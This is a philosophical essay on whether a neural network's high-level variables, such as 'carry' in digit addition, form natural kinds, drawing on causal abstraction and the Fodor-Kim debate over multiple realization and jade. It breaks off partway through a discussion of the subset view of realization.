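# Disjunctive realizers and natural kinds: when a neural network's high-level variable is a real category

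## Activations, abstract variables and natural kinds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-off functions, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers that training fixed) can recompute every step. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an explanation at that level gives people no grasp of the principles behind the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a shorter explanation with a few abstract variables, such as whether the digits of a sum produce a carry.

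An account like that puts one label on many different internal states. Philosophers have long argued over such labels, mostly using pains and minerals as examples. Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim disagreed about whether a category whose members differ physically can support laws and predictions, or is only a list under one name. Researchers can test a version of this dispute in neural networks, because they can read and overwrite every number inside one.

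### From activations to a simple model

A language model processes text in layers. For a given input, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, at each layer and each position in the text. Each list is called an activation. For example, "7+8=" and "6+9=" will usually produce different activations at the tenth layer at the equals sign.

The simple account is also a causal model, but a much smaller one. It consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. A model of adding two single digits, for example, has two inputs, each from 0 to 9. A variable called "carry" is 1 if the digits total 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Another variable holds the last digit of the total. The output is that digit, with a 1 in front of it if the carry is 1. Variables such as "carry" are called high-level variables.

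Of the 100 possible inputs (ordered pairs of digits), 45 give "carry = 1" and the other 55 give "carry = 0". A first digit of 1 carries only with 9, a first digit of 2 carries with 8 or 9, and so on up to 9, which carries with any digit from 1 to 9. That makes 1 + 2 + ... + 9 = 45 pairs that carry.

The second running example is the task of completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". A simple model of the task finds the name that occurs twice, which is also the subject of "gave", and answers with the other name. Its high-level variable, the subject, has the value "John" here. The value stays the same if the sentence begins "When John and Mary", or if the two of them go to a park and John hands over a letter.

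A map connects either model to a network. It is a function that takes an activation at a chosen place in the network and returns a value of the high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a way to construct one by running each input through both the network and the simple model, then assigning the network's activation the value that the simple model computed. The simple model has carry = 1 for 7+8, so the activation for 7+8 is assigned 1. The map therefore gives no value to lists of numbers that no input produces. If two inputs lead to exactly the same activation but the simple model gives them different values, no such function exists, so the proposed explanation fails before anyone runs an experiment.

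Running the map backwards gives the idea that everything else here depends on. Take one value and collect every activation that the map sends to it. In symbols, with π for the map and *a* for an activation, the collection for carry = 1 is

π⁻¹(1) = { *a* : π(*a*) = 1 }.

This is the realizer set of the value, and each activation in it is a realizer. If we fix the place in the network and the way the sum is written, the realizer set of "carry = 1" has at most 45 members, and fewer if, for instance, 7+8 and 8+7 produce the same activation.

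*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) specifies the weights of an example network small enough to work through by hand. The network judges whether two pairs of items are both "same" or both "different". Only the part that handles the first pair matters here. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two internal units. One unit computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second input minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0.

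| Inputs | Activation of the two units | High-level value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | same |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | same |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | different |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | different |

"Same" has one realizer. "Different" has two, each with a single active unit that is zero in the other. Grouping these two together does no harm because the weights leading out of the two units are identical, so the next layer receives only their sum, which is 1 in both cases. A reader can check this from the weights here, but language models can't be checked by inspection, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

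### Swapping activations

The usual experiment is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activation at the chosen place with the one the network computes for another input, the source. Say the base is 2+4 and the source is 7+8. The researcher makes the same change in the simple model. The carry comes from 7+8, so it is 1, and everything else comes from 2+4, so the last digit is 6. The simple model predicts 16.

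The test is useful because 16 is not the right answer to either sum. A network that ignored the swap would still answer 6. If the pasted list also held the last digit of 7+8, the answer could be 15, so researchers often swap only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. The same test works on the sentence. The source might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If its subject replaces the one in the original sentence, the simple model's answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

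Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the two models agree under all such interventions that the map covers. Write L for the network, H for the simple model and *i* for an intervention on the network. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the simple model, and let ω translate interventions likewise. The condition is

τ(Run(L with *i*)) = Run(H with ω(*i*)).

The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model. Trained networks seldom meet this condition perfectly, so researchers often report interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions whose outcome the high-level model predicts.

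Geiger and colleagues work through a larger version of the same-or-different network, with three shapes and four slots, which gives 81 inputs. Each of the two intermediate variables allows 81 × 81, or 6,561, swaps from a single source, and there are 81³, or over half a million, swaps that draw on two sources at once. A computer can run all of these, as well as all 10,000 combinations of base and source for one-digit addition in a single format. But the network doing the addition may also receive "seven plus eight", or the same digits in the middle column of a long sum, and there is no limit to the number of sentences in which John gives something to someone. Beyond toy cases, researchers test a sample and infer the rest, and they need to justify that inference.

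### Multiple realization

In philosophy, multiple realization means that one higher-level category has members of several distinct lower-level kinds. The standard example is pain, which Hilary Putnam observed in 1967 that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel although their nervous systems differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the debate from Putnam and distinguishes realization from realizability. Realization concerns the realizers that actually exist, while realizability also includes those that merely could exist, such as a Martian with green slime for a brain. For networks, the actual cases are the ones that matter, but they have to include activations that some input would produce, even if no one has tried that input.

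Most of the philosophical examples compare one species with another. A remark by Terence Horgan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a closer precedent for networks: "Multiple realizability might well begin at home." Horgan meant that a single mental state might have radically different neural realizers even in one person at one moment, though he added that nobody knew whether it did. A trained network with frozen weights is also a single individual, and people can find out whether one of its states has radically different realizers.

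Multiple realization depends on whether the realizer set divides into realizer classes, parts whose members share a region of activation space, a location in the network or a way of being produced. In the small network above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two such classes with a single member each. Differences between activations are not enough for multiple realization. Forty-five slightly different lists of numbers that sit close together, and that later layers process in the same way, are like 45 slightly different copies of one key.

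A mixed realizer set is not a fault in itself, either. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson is too specific, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet as well. "Red" is the better cause to cite because it leaves out the exact shade, which doesn't affect whether the bird pecks. A good high-level variable similarly leaves out differences between activations that have no relevant effect. The danger is that it may also leave out a difference that matters somewhere downstream.

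### Kinds and projection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than people's interests. All samples of zinc form a natural kind, while Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar do not. One usual criterion is that a kind should permit inductive inference. For example, a chemist who has examined some zinc can infer a good deal about zinc nobody has examined. Accounts differ on what else a kind needs and what makes such inferences work.

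Everything inside a neural network is man-made, but artificial members don't disqualify a natural kind, since synthetic vitamin C is still vitamin C. Whether all the members of a natural kind can be artificial is open to debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We don't need to settle that here, because interpretability is concerned with whether a kind supports induction, and kinds made up of artificial things may or may not do so, just like other kinds.

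A category that passes the inductive test is called "projectible", meaning that its observed members give evidence about its unobserved ones. The best-known category that fails is "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second generalization implies that any emeralds not examined before the date are blue, though it doesn't imply that any emerald changes colour. Everyone projects "green" rather than "grue", and the observations alone do not explain why.

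In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) described a projectible predicate as one that is true of all and only the things of some kind. This links projectibility to kinds but leaves open what a kind is. According to Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, most theories treat projectibility as necessary but not sufficient for a natural kind, whereas on Valero's own account the degree of projectibility alone determines whether a category is a natural kind.

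It is easy to construct a grue-like variable from activations. Suppose a researcher swaps activations from 30 of the 45 carrying pairs into the base 2+4 and gets 16 every time. Now define a value G whose realizers are those 30 activations together with the activations of all the untested non-carrying pairs. Every tested realizer of G changed the output from 6 to 16, but we shouldn't expect the untested ones to do so. No researcher would propose G by hand, because its definition mentions what people have tested. But a map that a computer has fitted to the tested cases could have the same flaw without any mention of testing to reveal it. Geiger and colleagues, in the paper on computational explanation, note that methods which learn where a variable is located become more prone to overfitting as they become more powerful.

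### The question

A category can also fail to project without any trick in its definition. Of the 45 carrying pairs, 17 contain a nine and 28 do not. Imagine a network that represents the carry in one region of activation space for the 28 and in another for the 17. A researcher swaps in activations from the 28, and each time the network does what the simple model predicts. Those results may give the researcher little reason to expect the same for the 17.

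When several classes of activation realize one value of a high-level variable, the value behaves as a kind should if evidence that some classes have the effects the high-level model predicts is also evidence about the others. Otherwise, two categories share a name, and each needs its own tests. A value may behave as a kind for some effects but not others. For example, evidence from some classes of activation that realize a carry might project to the other classes for the carry's effect on the first digit of a two-digit answer, but not for its effect on the next column of a longer sum.

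"Carry" is certainly useful shorthand, but whether it is a natural kind is a separate question, and people easily confuse the two. "Carry = 1" is short for "the digits total 10 or more". Arithmetic guarantees that this is true of 45 pairs of digits, and it would be true even if no network had ever added anything.

Correct outputs don't settle the matter either, because a network could answer all 100 sums from a stored table without ever computing a carry. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write that a common reason for looking inside networks is that many algorithms can solve the same task. A network can also have a carry variable and still give a wrong answer. If the activation for 5+5 has the effects that non-carrying activations normally have, the network will answer 0, and the carry variable explains the mistake.

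In the interpretability literature, Geiger and colleagues come closest to this question, late in their paper on explanation. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm on the inputs someone has studied, then ask what happens if the variable exists only on that narrow set. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child fails when arrows replace the faces, whatever state tracked "sameness" did so, at best, within a limited domain. They conclude that implementation differs from good explanation, because a good explanation should help predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. That seems right, and it makes realizers outside the original sample especially important.

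Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, and they would judge decompositions by how well they serve causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone who agrees can still ask about projection, because once a researcher has proposed a variable and said what it should predict, there is a fact about whether evidence from some of its realizers supports predictions about the rest.

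To judge whether a variable is a kind, the researcher first sets a standard for what would make it one. The researcher then defines the variable and its map, finds the realizers and sorts them into classes. The next step is to test both familiar realizers and ones that were not used to build the map. The researcher uses the results to decide whether to keep the variable, split it or drop it.

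## Fodor's disjunctions and Kim's jade

The dispute began over whether economics, psychology and all the other sciences reduce to physics. Positivist philosophers of science typically held that they would in the long run, partly because everything these sciences study seems to be physical. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, was willing to accept that every event is a physical event, but he denied that the reduction follows.

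### Bridge laws and Gresham's law

To reduce a science to physics, in the sense Fodor attacked, is to derive its laws from physical ones. Suppose that psychology has a law on which situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. Reducing it takes three more laws:

S₁ ↔ P₁,  S₂ ↔ P₂,  P₁ → P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are types in physics. The two statements with double arrows are bridge laws, which match a type in one science with a type in the other. Together the three statements imply the original law, because a case of S₁ is a case of P₁, which brings about a case of P₂, which is a case of S₂.

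Fodor takes the kinds of a science to be, roughly, the types that occur in its laws. Objects that have ended up within three miles of the Eiffel Tower do not form a kind, for example, because no science has a law about that type. He admits that this definition is circular, since people who disagree about which types are kinds will disagree, for the same reasons, about which statements are laws. For economics to reduce to physics, every type in an economic law would need a bridge law linking it to a type in physics. Bridge laws are themselves laws, so the types they link are kinds, and every kind in economics would have to match a kind in physics.

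Fodor thinks this very unlikely. His example is Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. (If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other.) The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or" (a disjunction), which Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive". The list would have to include every form of money that the laws of nature permit, because a bridge law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Monetary exchanges do have interesting properties in common, but physics doesn't describe those properties.

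An opponent might put the whole list into the bridge law. With ∨ for "or", it would read

S₁ ↔ P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ.

Fodor accepts that this is true, but he doesn't think it is a law. Each item on the first list may have its own physical law connecting it with an item on the list for S₂. It then follows logically that anything on the first list brings about something on the second, but Fodor thinks a statement can follow from laws without being one. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. He does not think it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat, although that is true. Someone could insist that it is a law, but they would have to stop defining kinds as the types that occur in laws, and Fodor doesn't know what the alternative would be.

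In a network that adds, S₁ could be "carry = 1" and S₂ could be "the answer begins with 1". If the network represents the carry in two separate regions of activation space, a different chain of computation may lead from each region to a leading 1. On Fodor's view, the generalization about the carry can still be a good one. The two chains make it true, even if the only description of the activations that covers both regions is a list.

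Fodor's account also leaves room for exceptions. If no physical law connects some realizer of S₁ with any realizer of S₂, the law about S₁ has an exception even though no physical law does. Suppose, as before, that the activation for 5+5 has the effects that non-carrying activations normally have. This is an exception to the generalization about carrying, but the network still does every multiplication correctly. Fodor would keep the generalization and look to the lower level to explain the exception. He points out that economists could get rid of exceptions by recognising as many kinds of monetary system as there are physical forms of money, but they would then have no generalizations left to state.

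Fodor limits how much realizers can differ. For example, if psychologists sort mental events by the behaviour they lead to, the neural events that realize one type of mental event must have the same behavioural consequences, but they can differ in any other way. He adds that neurology, or some more basic science, might explain why such different events have the same consequences.

### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that mental states have many physical realizers, but asked what disqualifies a wild disjunction from appearing in a law. Fodor's definition is circular on this point, because a statement fails to be a law if it contains a non-kind, and a non-kind is whatever no law contains. Kim found an independent reason in the way people confirm laws.

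Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Before anyone knew this, people could have taken "Jade is green" for a law supported by millions of green samples. (Real jade also comes in other colours, but that doesn't affect the argument.) The statement also has one of the usual marks of a law, since it applies to cases that never occurred. If this pebble were jade, it would be jadeite or nephrite, and green in either case.

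But a law should also be projectible. "All the coins in my pocket are copper" is not, because looking at five of the coins tells you little about the sixth. Kim asks us to imagine discovering that all those millions of green samples were jadeite. Nobody would then still consider "Jade is green" well confirmed, because the samples strongly support "Jadeite is green" but are no evidence for "Nephrite is green".

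Suppose that, before looking at any samples, you give "All jadeite is green" and "All nephrite is green" a probability of 1/2 each and treat them as independent. The probability that all jade is green is then 1/4. The green jadeite samples push the first probability close to 1, which raises the probability that all jade is green to about 1/2. In one sense, then, the samples support the statement about jade, but they leave the probability that all nephrite is green at 1/2. The statement about all jade can't become more probable than that until somebody looks at some nephrite, however many pieces of green jadeite turn up.

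In the addition example, the 28 pairs that carry and contain no nine could correspond to jadeite, and the 17 that carry and contain a nine to nephrite. A high score on the 28 would then be the same sort of partial support.

### Cheap confirmation and emeralds

Kim argues that if we let disjunctions project freely, we could confirm almost anything. Suppose that observing many Fs that are G confirms "All Fs are G". Each of these Fs is also F or H, whatever H may be. If the same observations also confirmed "All things that are F or H are G", they would confirm "All Hs are G", which follows from it. We would have confirmed a statement about Hs without observing any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives an example. Sexually active men do not become pregnant, and each of them is a sexually active adult. By this procedure, observing the men would confirm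 that no sexually active adult becomes pregnant, and therefore that no sexually active woman does.

That article attributes to Kim the premise that evidence for a statement is also evidence for whatever the statement implies. Kim actually says that anything implied by a *well-confirmed* statement is itself well confirmed, and he distinguishes this in a footnote from the other principle, which philosophers dispute. In the example above, the jadeite samples doubled the probability that all jade is green, which implies that all nephrite is green, but they did not change the probability that all nephrite is green. This contradicts the disputed principle but not Kim's, because the statement about jade never became well confirmed.

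The obvious objection is that a genuine kind can also be written as a disjunction. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so "All emeralds are green" is equivalent to two statements, one about each group, and it still seems to be a law. Kim agrees that African and non-African emeralds together make up a well-behaved kind. He says a disjunction causes trouble only when the things it joins are heterogeneous, meaning that they lack the similarity we expect of members of one kind. We believe that emeralds from different continents have that similarity, and that jadeite and nephrite lack it.

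This seems right, but it depends entirely on what "heterogeneous" means. Kim suggests in a footnote that two kinds are heterogeneous if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. That definition makes "a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not a kind" trivially true, and it brings Kim close to the circularity he complained about in Fodor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that the argument from confirmation seems to depend on a further, metaphysical argument about similarity.

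Interpretability researchers have had the same intuition about "or". In discussing what counts as a feature of a network, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats "cat" and "car" as two features but "cat+car" as a mixture. Kim would agree that combining two properties doesn't automatically produce a third, though he allows that it sometimes does. "Carry = 1" might be a mixture like "cat+car", or it might be like "emerald". We can't tell which just from the fact that it can be written as a disjunction.

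### Pain and causal powers

Kim then applied the jade example to psychology. Fodor had said that the list of pain's neural realizers was unfit for laws, while pain itself was a good kind. Kim asked why pain should be any fitter for laws than the list, if it is a matter of law that something is in pain exactly when it has one of the states on the list. He presses this especially on functionalists, who say that to be in pain is to have some state with the right causes and effects. If only three states fit that description, one in humans, one in reptiles and one in Martians, then having some state that fits it is the same as having the first, the second or the third, and pain is just as disjunctive as the list, even though it has a shorter name.

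Kim's example of a possible law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose experiments have confirmed this for humans. It holds for humans because of how their brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently. So we shouldn't expect the generalization to hold for Martians just because it holds for us.

Kim also gives a more direct argument from two principles. First, science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, so members of one kind must have similar powers. Second, when a physical state realizes a mental state, that instance of the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. Kim calls this the Causal Inheritance Principle. He says that denying it means believing in higher-level powers that nothing at the lower level accounts for, which he thinks a serious physicalist would find intolerable.

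A pain has the causal powers of its realizer. If human and Martian realizers have different powers, then human and Martian pains do too, so they belong to different kinds. Pain therefore divides into as many kinds as it has types of realizer. Kim thinks the two arguments are connected, because causal powers involve laws and laws are regularities that we can project, but he says he has only sketched the connection.

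The direct argument explains "heterogeneous" better than the footnote did, by defining it as having different causal powers. But it also assumes, as Kim acknowledges, that the realizers are heterogeneous in this sense. His opponents had insisted for twenty years that the realizers of pain were highly varied, and he accepted their claim. Philosophers still disagree about what this means for higher-level explanations, and *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) recasts Kim's challenge as a problem of "replacement without loss".

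### Local reduction

Kim did not want to abolish psychology. His proposal was to reduce it one type of creature at a time. A bridge law for pain in general is impossible if pain has many realizers, but a bridge law can have a restriction built into it. For a species or type of physical structure T, a mental state M and a physical state P, it says

T → (M ↔ P),

that is, in anything of type T, M occurs exactly when P does. If there are enough laws of this form for humans, we can derive human psychology from human neurobiology, and do the same for reptiles with a different set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with temperature, which is one mechanical property in a gas and a different one in a plasma. On that view physicists did reduce the theory of heat, but they did it piecemeal.

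Local reduction eliminates little. People still have pains and "pain" is still a useful concept, just as pieces of jade still exist and jewellers still need the word. Kim compares pain with tables, which exist even though there are no laws about tables as such. Anyone who wants a psychology of all creatures can still have one if they treat it as several theories joined by "and", but Kim warns them to be careful, above all, with their inductions.

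Even "human pain" may be too broad a category, because human brains differ from one another and one person's brain changes with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists have found it worthwhile to look for what members of a species share. If they were wrong, the types would have to be narrower, possibly too narrow to be worth studying. He regards this as a practical problem that doesn't affect the metaphysics.

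In a network, a researcher who gave a separate account of each of the 45 carrying activations would have a 45-entry table instead of an explanation. Local reduction helps only if the realizers fall into a few classes, each with enough members to generalize over.

### The argument in a network

The best-known uses of multiple realizability in discussions of deep learning compare neural networks with people. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) regard neural networks as the most plausible examples so far of human cognitive capacities realized in something other than a brain. They ask whether this would make the study of the mind independent of the study of brains and networks, and they distinguish two claims that people often conflate. Ontological autonomy is the claim that psychological kinds are not identical with implementation-level kinds,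 while methodological autonomy is the claim that people who study the mind can and must ignore its implementation. They conclude that multiple realization supports only the ontological claim.

They illustrate this with chess, which you can play with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so no physical description defines a pawn. But if you had to work out the rules by watching, seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape and size would be a strong clue that they move in the same way. Similarly, a researcher can believe that "carry" is not identical with any one pattern of activation and still learn a lot about it by looking at activations.

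This seems clearly right about method. The ontological claim is less secure, because McGrath and Russin reach it by granting Fodor's premise that psychological kinds are not wildly disjunctive physical kinds. Kim would draw the opposite conclusion from this premise. He thinks that if the realizers of pain are a wild disjunction, then pain is not an independent kind and may not be a kind at all.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, is more sceptical that different systems could realize the same mental states. Cao argues that what a part of the brain does limits what else could do the same job, especially since the brain's information processing is closely tied to its metabolism. But Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about the multiple realizability of very specific capacities under restrictive conditions, because fewer properties matter for them. The variables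 in this report are similarly narrow. A carry only has to convey to later layers which of two values it has, so its realizers can differ a lot.

Some AI safety researchers have also applied the idea within a single network, arguing that very different activation patterns can produce the same behaviour. This case is closer to our question, so it is worth checking which of Kim's premises hold there.

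Kim needs the premise that what happens at the lower level fixes what happens at the higher one. For minds this is a substantial claim, which dualists reject. For networks it is true by construction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network as entirely defined by its low-level facts, even though some phenomena are not apparent from those facts alone. Once training has fixed the weights, we can write the network's output as

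output = *f*(*a*, *c*),

where *a* is the activation at the place we are studying and *c* is everything else that the later layers receive, such as activations at other positions in the text. (If a program then picks the next word at random, the output is the list of probabilities it picks from.) No third input called "carry" adds anything. So the Causal Inheritance Principle holds as well, with the small qualification that an activation has its effects only in combination with *c*. The carry for 7+8 does whatever the activation for 7+8 does.

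The argument also works only if one value has several types of realizer. Like Horgan, Kim allows for this within a single system, and he says the realizer of a mental state in that system can then be a disjunction. In the small same-or-different network, the realizer of "different" is (1, 0) or (0, 1). A "local" reduction here would apply only within a realizer class.

### Whether the realizers are heterogeneous

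The remaining premise is that the realizers have different causal powers. For jade, Kim could rely on chemistry, because molecular structure determines and explains so many properties of minerals that a difference in structure is a good reason to expect other differences. For pain, he could rely on what his opponents had already said. Someone who studies a network can rely on neither, because no theory comparable to chemistry distinguishes deep differences between two lists of activations from superficial ones.

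We can't tell from the distance between two activations either, because the later layers may ignore that distance. If we leave aside the input from the second pair of items, one unit in the next layer of the small network multiplies each of the two numbers by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1 in the actual network, but in an altered version the second weight is 0.

| Activation | High-level value | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Sum with weights 1 and 0 |
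|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | different | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | different | 1 | 0 |

The two realizers of "different" are the same lists of numbers in both versions of the network, so they are equally far apart in each. The unit responds identically to both realizers in the actual network, but in the altered one it responds to (0, 1) as it does to a case of "same". A researcher who had tested only (1, 0) would get the predicted result in both networks and would be wrong about (0, 1) in the altered one. Whether realizers are heterogeneous therefore depends on the weights that read them. A language model has many sets of weights that read the same activation, and a difference between realizers may affect the output of one set but not another.

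Fodor and Kim should agree about both versions. When the weights are equal, the two realizers have the same effect on this unit, which satisfies Fodor, and the same causal powers with respect to it, which satisfies Kim. The weights also explain the shared effect at a lower level, as Fodor hoped neurology might. In the altered version the realizers don't have the same effect, so neither philosopher has a reason to defend "different" as a kind for predicting what the unit does.

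Fodor and Kim differ over a third case. Suppose that one group of later units reads the carry for the 28 pairs without a nine, another group reads it for the 17 with a nine, and both groups put a 1 at the front of the answer. This matches Fodor's diagram of the two lists, in which every item on the first list has its own law. Fodor can point out that "carry = 1 produces a leading 1" is true and covers all 45 pairs, but Kim can respond that it is true for two unrelated reasons, so success with the 28 tells us little about the 17. Kim's point matters more to someone who wants to predict what the network will do with untested realizers. There are good replies to Kim, though, and they depend on what standard we set for a kind.

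Functionalists define pain partly by its effects, so a state that lacks those effects doesn't count as pain. But the map for "carry" goes by the input, so the activation for 9+8 is a realizer of "carry = 1" whatever the network does with it. This makes the carry a harder case, because researchers have to test the invariance condition, which requires realizers of the same value to have the same downstream effects.

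A poorly chosen description can have many realizers, as jade does, so having many doesn't show that the level of description was chosen well. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) calls multiple realizability the signature of a well-chosen level, which is a fair account of successful cases such as money or the bird that pecks at anything red. So it isn't obvious what to expect before anyone runs the tests.

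Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives a reason to expect cases like jade fairly often. Freeborn hypothesizes that deep networks tend to understand a domain through disconnected components that work locally. Networks can fit the same data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify the patches once the predictions are good enough. Unification typically happens only where something strongly favours simpler solutions. If this is right, training could easily leave a network with separate mechanisms for different groups of carrying pairs.

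## Choosing a standard for kinds

A network might learn one mechanism for the 28 carrying pairs that don't contain a nine and another for the 17 that do. Whether "carry = 1" is then a kind depends on what we require of kinds. Kim required that members of a kind have similar causal powers and that evidence about some members bear on the rest. The philosophers who replied to him proposed other requirements or weaker versions of his. A researcher should choose a standard before running any tests, because the standards require different evidence and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same variable.

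### Open and closed lists

In *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), Fodor replied to Kim partly by arguing that pain, unlike jade, has an open list of possible realizers. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so glass treated to look and behave like jade still wouldn't be jade. But something made of silicon could be in pain, even if nothing made of silicon ever has been.

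For one-digit sums in a single format, the list of activations that realize the carry is closed. It becomes open once the network may also receive "seven plus eight" or a column in the middle of a long sum. By Fodor's standard, then, a generalization about the carry should continue to hold as new realizers are found.

But openness may not help him. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, thinks the distinction makes Kim's argument stronger. Pain and its list of possible realizers go together by natural necessity, and an open list looks even less projectible than a closed one.

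Kim held that if pain and the list cover the same cases in every physically possible world, then either both are projectible or neither is. Loewer (2009) reports in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* that Fodor also replied that confirmation depends on the predicates we use as well as the cases they cover. That is true of what people are justified in believing. Someone who has only a list of 45 activations has less reason to predict anything about a new one than someone who knows that all 45 come from digits totalling 10 or more.

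Block thinks Kim needs a different notion, which he calls objective projectibility. It concerns how strongly the evidence supports a prediction, whether or not anyone knows that two descriptions cover the same cases. This notion seems better for judging a network variable, because relabelling a set of activations doesn't change what happens when a researcher pastes them into the network.

Loewer mainly objects to Fodor's claim that the special sciences have laws over and above those of physics. If two worlds had exactly the same physical facts and laws, but Gresham's law were an extra, irreducible law in only one of them, the same coins would disappear from circulation in both. The same claims about what would have happened under other policies would be true in both, and economists would make the same successful predictions. The extra law would make no difference, except perhaps to claims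 about what would happen if physics were different.

If you copy a network's file of weights, no experiment could show that the original obeys an irreducible law about carrying and the copy does not. Loewer prefers a weaker view, on which the special sciences have their own concepts and evidence, but physics determines which of their generalizations hold. That view is enough for interpretability researchers. They can still require, as Fodor does, that a generalization hold for new realizers, but they need a reason to expect that it will.

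### Teacups and toothache

Block tries to supply the reason. He agrees with Kim about lists of unrelated things. For instance, records of 50,000 people with arthritis whom ibuprofen helped can't confirm that the drug helps everyone with "arthritis or lupus", because the records contain nothing about lupus. But Block denies that the realizers of an interesting property are usually as unrelated as arthritis and lupus.

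Block gives two reasons. The first, which he calls the Disney Principle, is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description, and things made within the same limits will resemble one another. The name refers to Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk. A real object would need more structure than a teacup has to do either. The second reason is that natural selection, learning and design push different materials towards the same results. For example, pens work on various principles, but almost all are made of materials that don't dissolve in ink.

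Selection and design alone produce only shallow similarities, and Block says there are no deep scientific laws of pens. He expects deeper similarities when a function is complex and can be performed in only a few ways, because selection must then arrive at one of them. Eyes that evolved separately should share some principles, since light has to reach a sensitive surface without losing its information and few materials are transparent enough to allow this.

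Block thinks that whether something is a kind is relative to an effect and a matter of degree. One of his examples comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one thing will also respond to similar things, with a probability that falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar. Shepard found this in pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code, and he showed that a good engineer would build a creature that way. Block would expect the same curve in the next evolved creature we examine, whatever its brain is like. By contrast, pilots in unpressurized planes during the Second World War felt pain from old dental work done without local anaesthetic. That probably comes from how human bodies happen to realize pain, so Block wouldn't expect it in creatures whose pains have different realizers, unless they had inherited it from a common ancestor.

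Block even softens the verdict on jade. People count both minerals as jade partly because of how they look, and there are a limited number of ways to make a stone look like that. A million green samples of jadeite therefore give us some small reason to expect green nephrite. The earlier calculation ruled this out by treating the colors of the two minerals as independent.

Applying Block's standard to a network variable means measuring how well results from one realizer class predict results from another, for a particular effect. The carry might project very well for the first digit of the answer and badly for how much random noise it takes to disrupt the calculation. Projection should also depend on how many ways there are to do the task. A network can store the answers to all 100 one-digit sums in a table, so little makes the realizers of a one-digit carry alike. There are 10²⁰ pairs of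 ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a network that adds them reliably has to use some more general method.

The weakness of this standard is that nobody knows how tight the limits are. Block admits this about minds, and says that we therefore don't know how wrong Kim is. A researcher who calls the carry a kind "to some degree" says almost nothing without also naming an effect and reporting a measured rate of success on another realizer class.

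Godman (2014) also argues, in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, that if all we know about some structures is that selection favoured them for one function, we can predict little more than that they perform it. All eyes respond to light, for example, but anyone who studies vision already knows that. Godman cites Mark Couch's work on eyes, which found few generalizations that hold across all the different structures.

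Godman therefore wants a kind to support a variety of predictions, including ones that are not obvious from how we picked out its members. John Stuart Mill similarly counted "horse" as a kind because horses have a great many properties in common, but not "white horse", because white horses share only their colour beyond what all horses share. By this stricter standard, a carry variable that predicts only the leading 1 would be more like "white horse".

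### Overlapping powers

Kim's more direct argument said that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer. Lenny Clapp is one of several philosophers who dropped "exactly". *The Subset View of Realization* lists him, with Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson, among the defenders of the idea that the higher-level property has only some of its realizer's powers. Write S(M) for the set of causal powers that belong to a property M, and suppose that its realizers are P₁ to Pₙ. M's powers must be among those of every realizer, so

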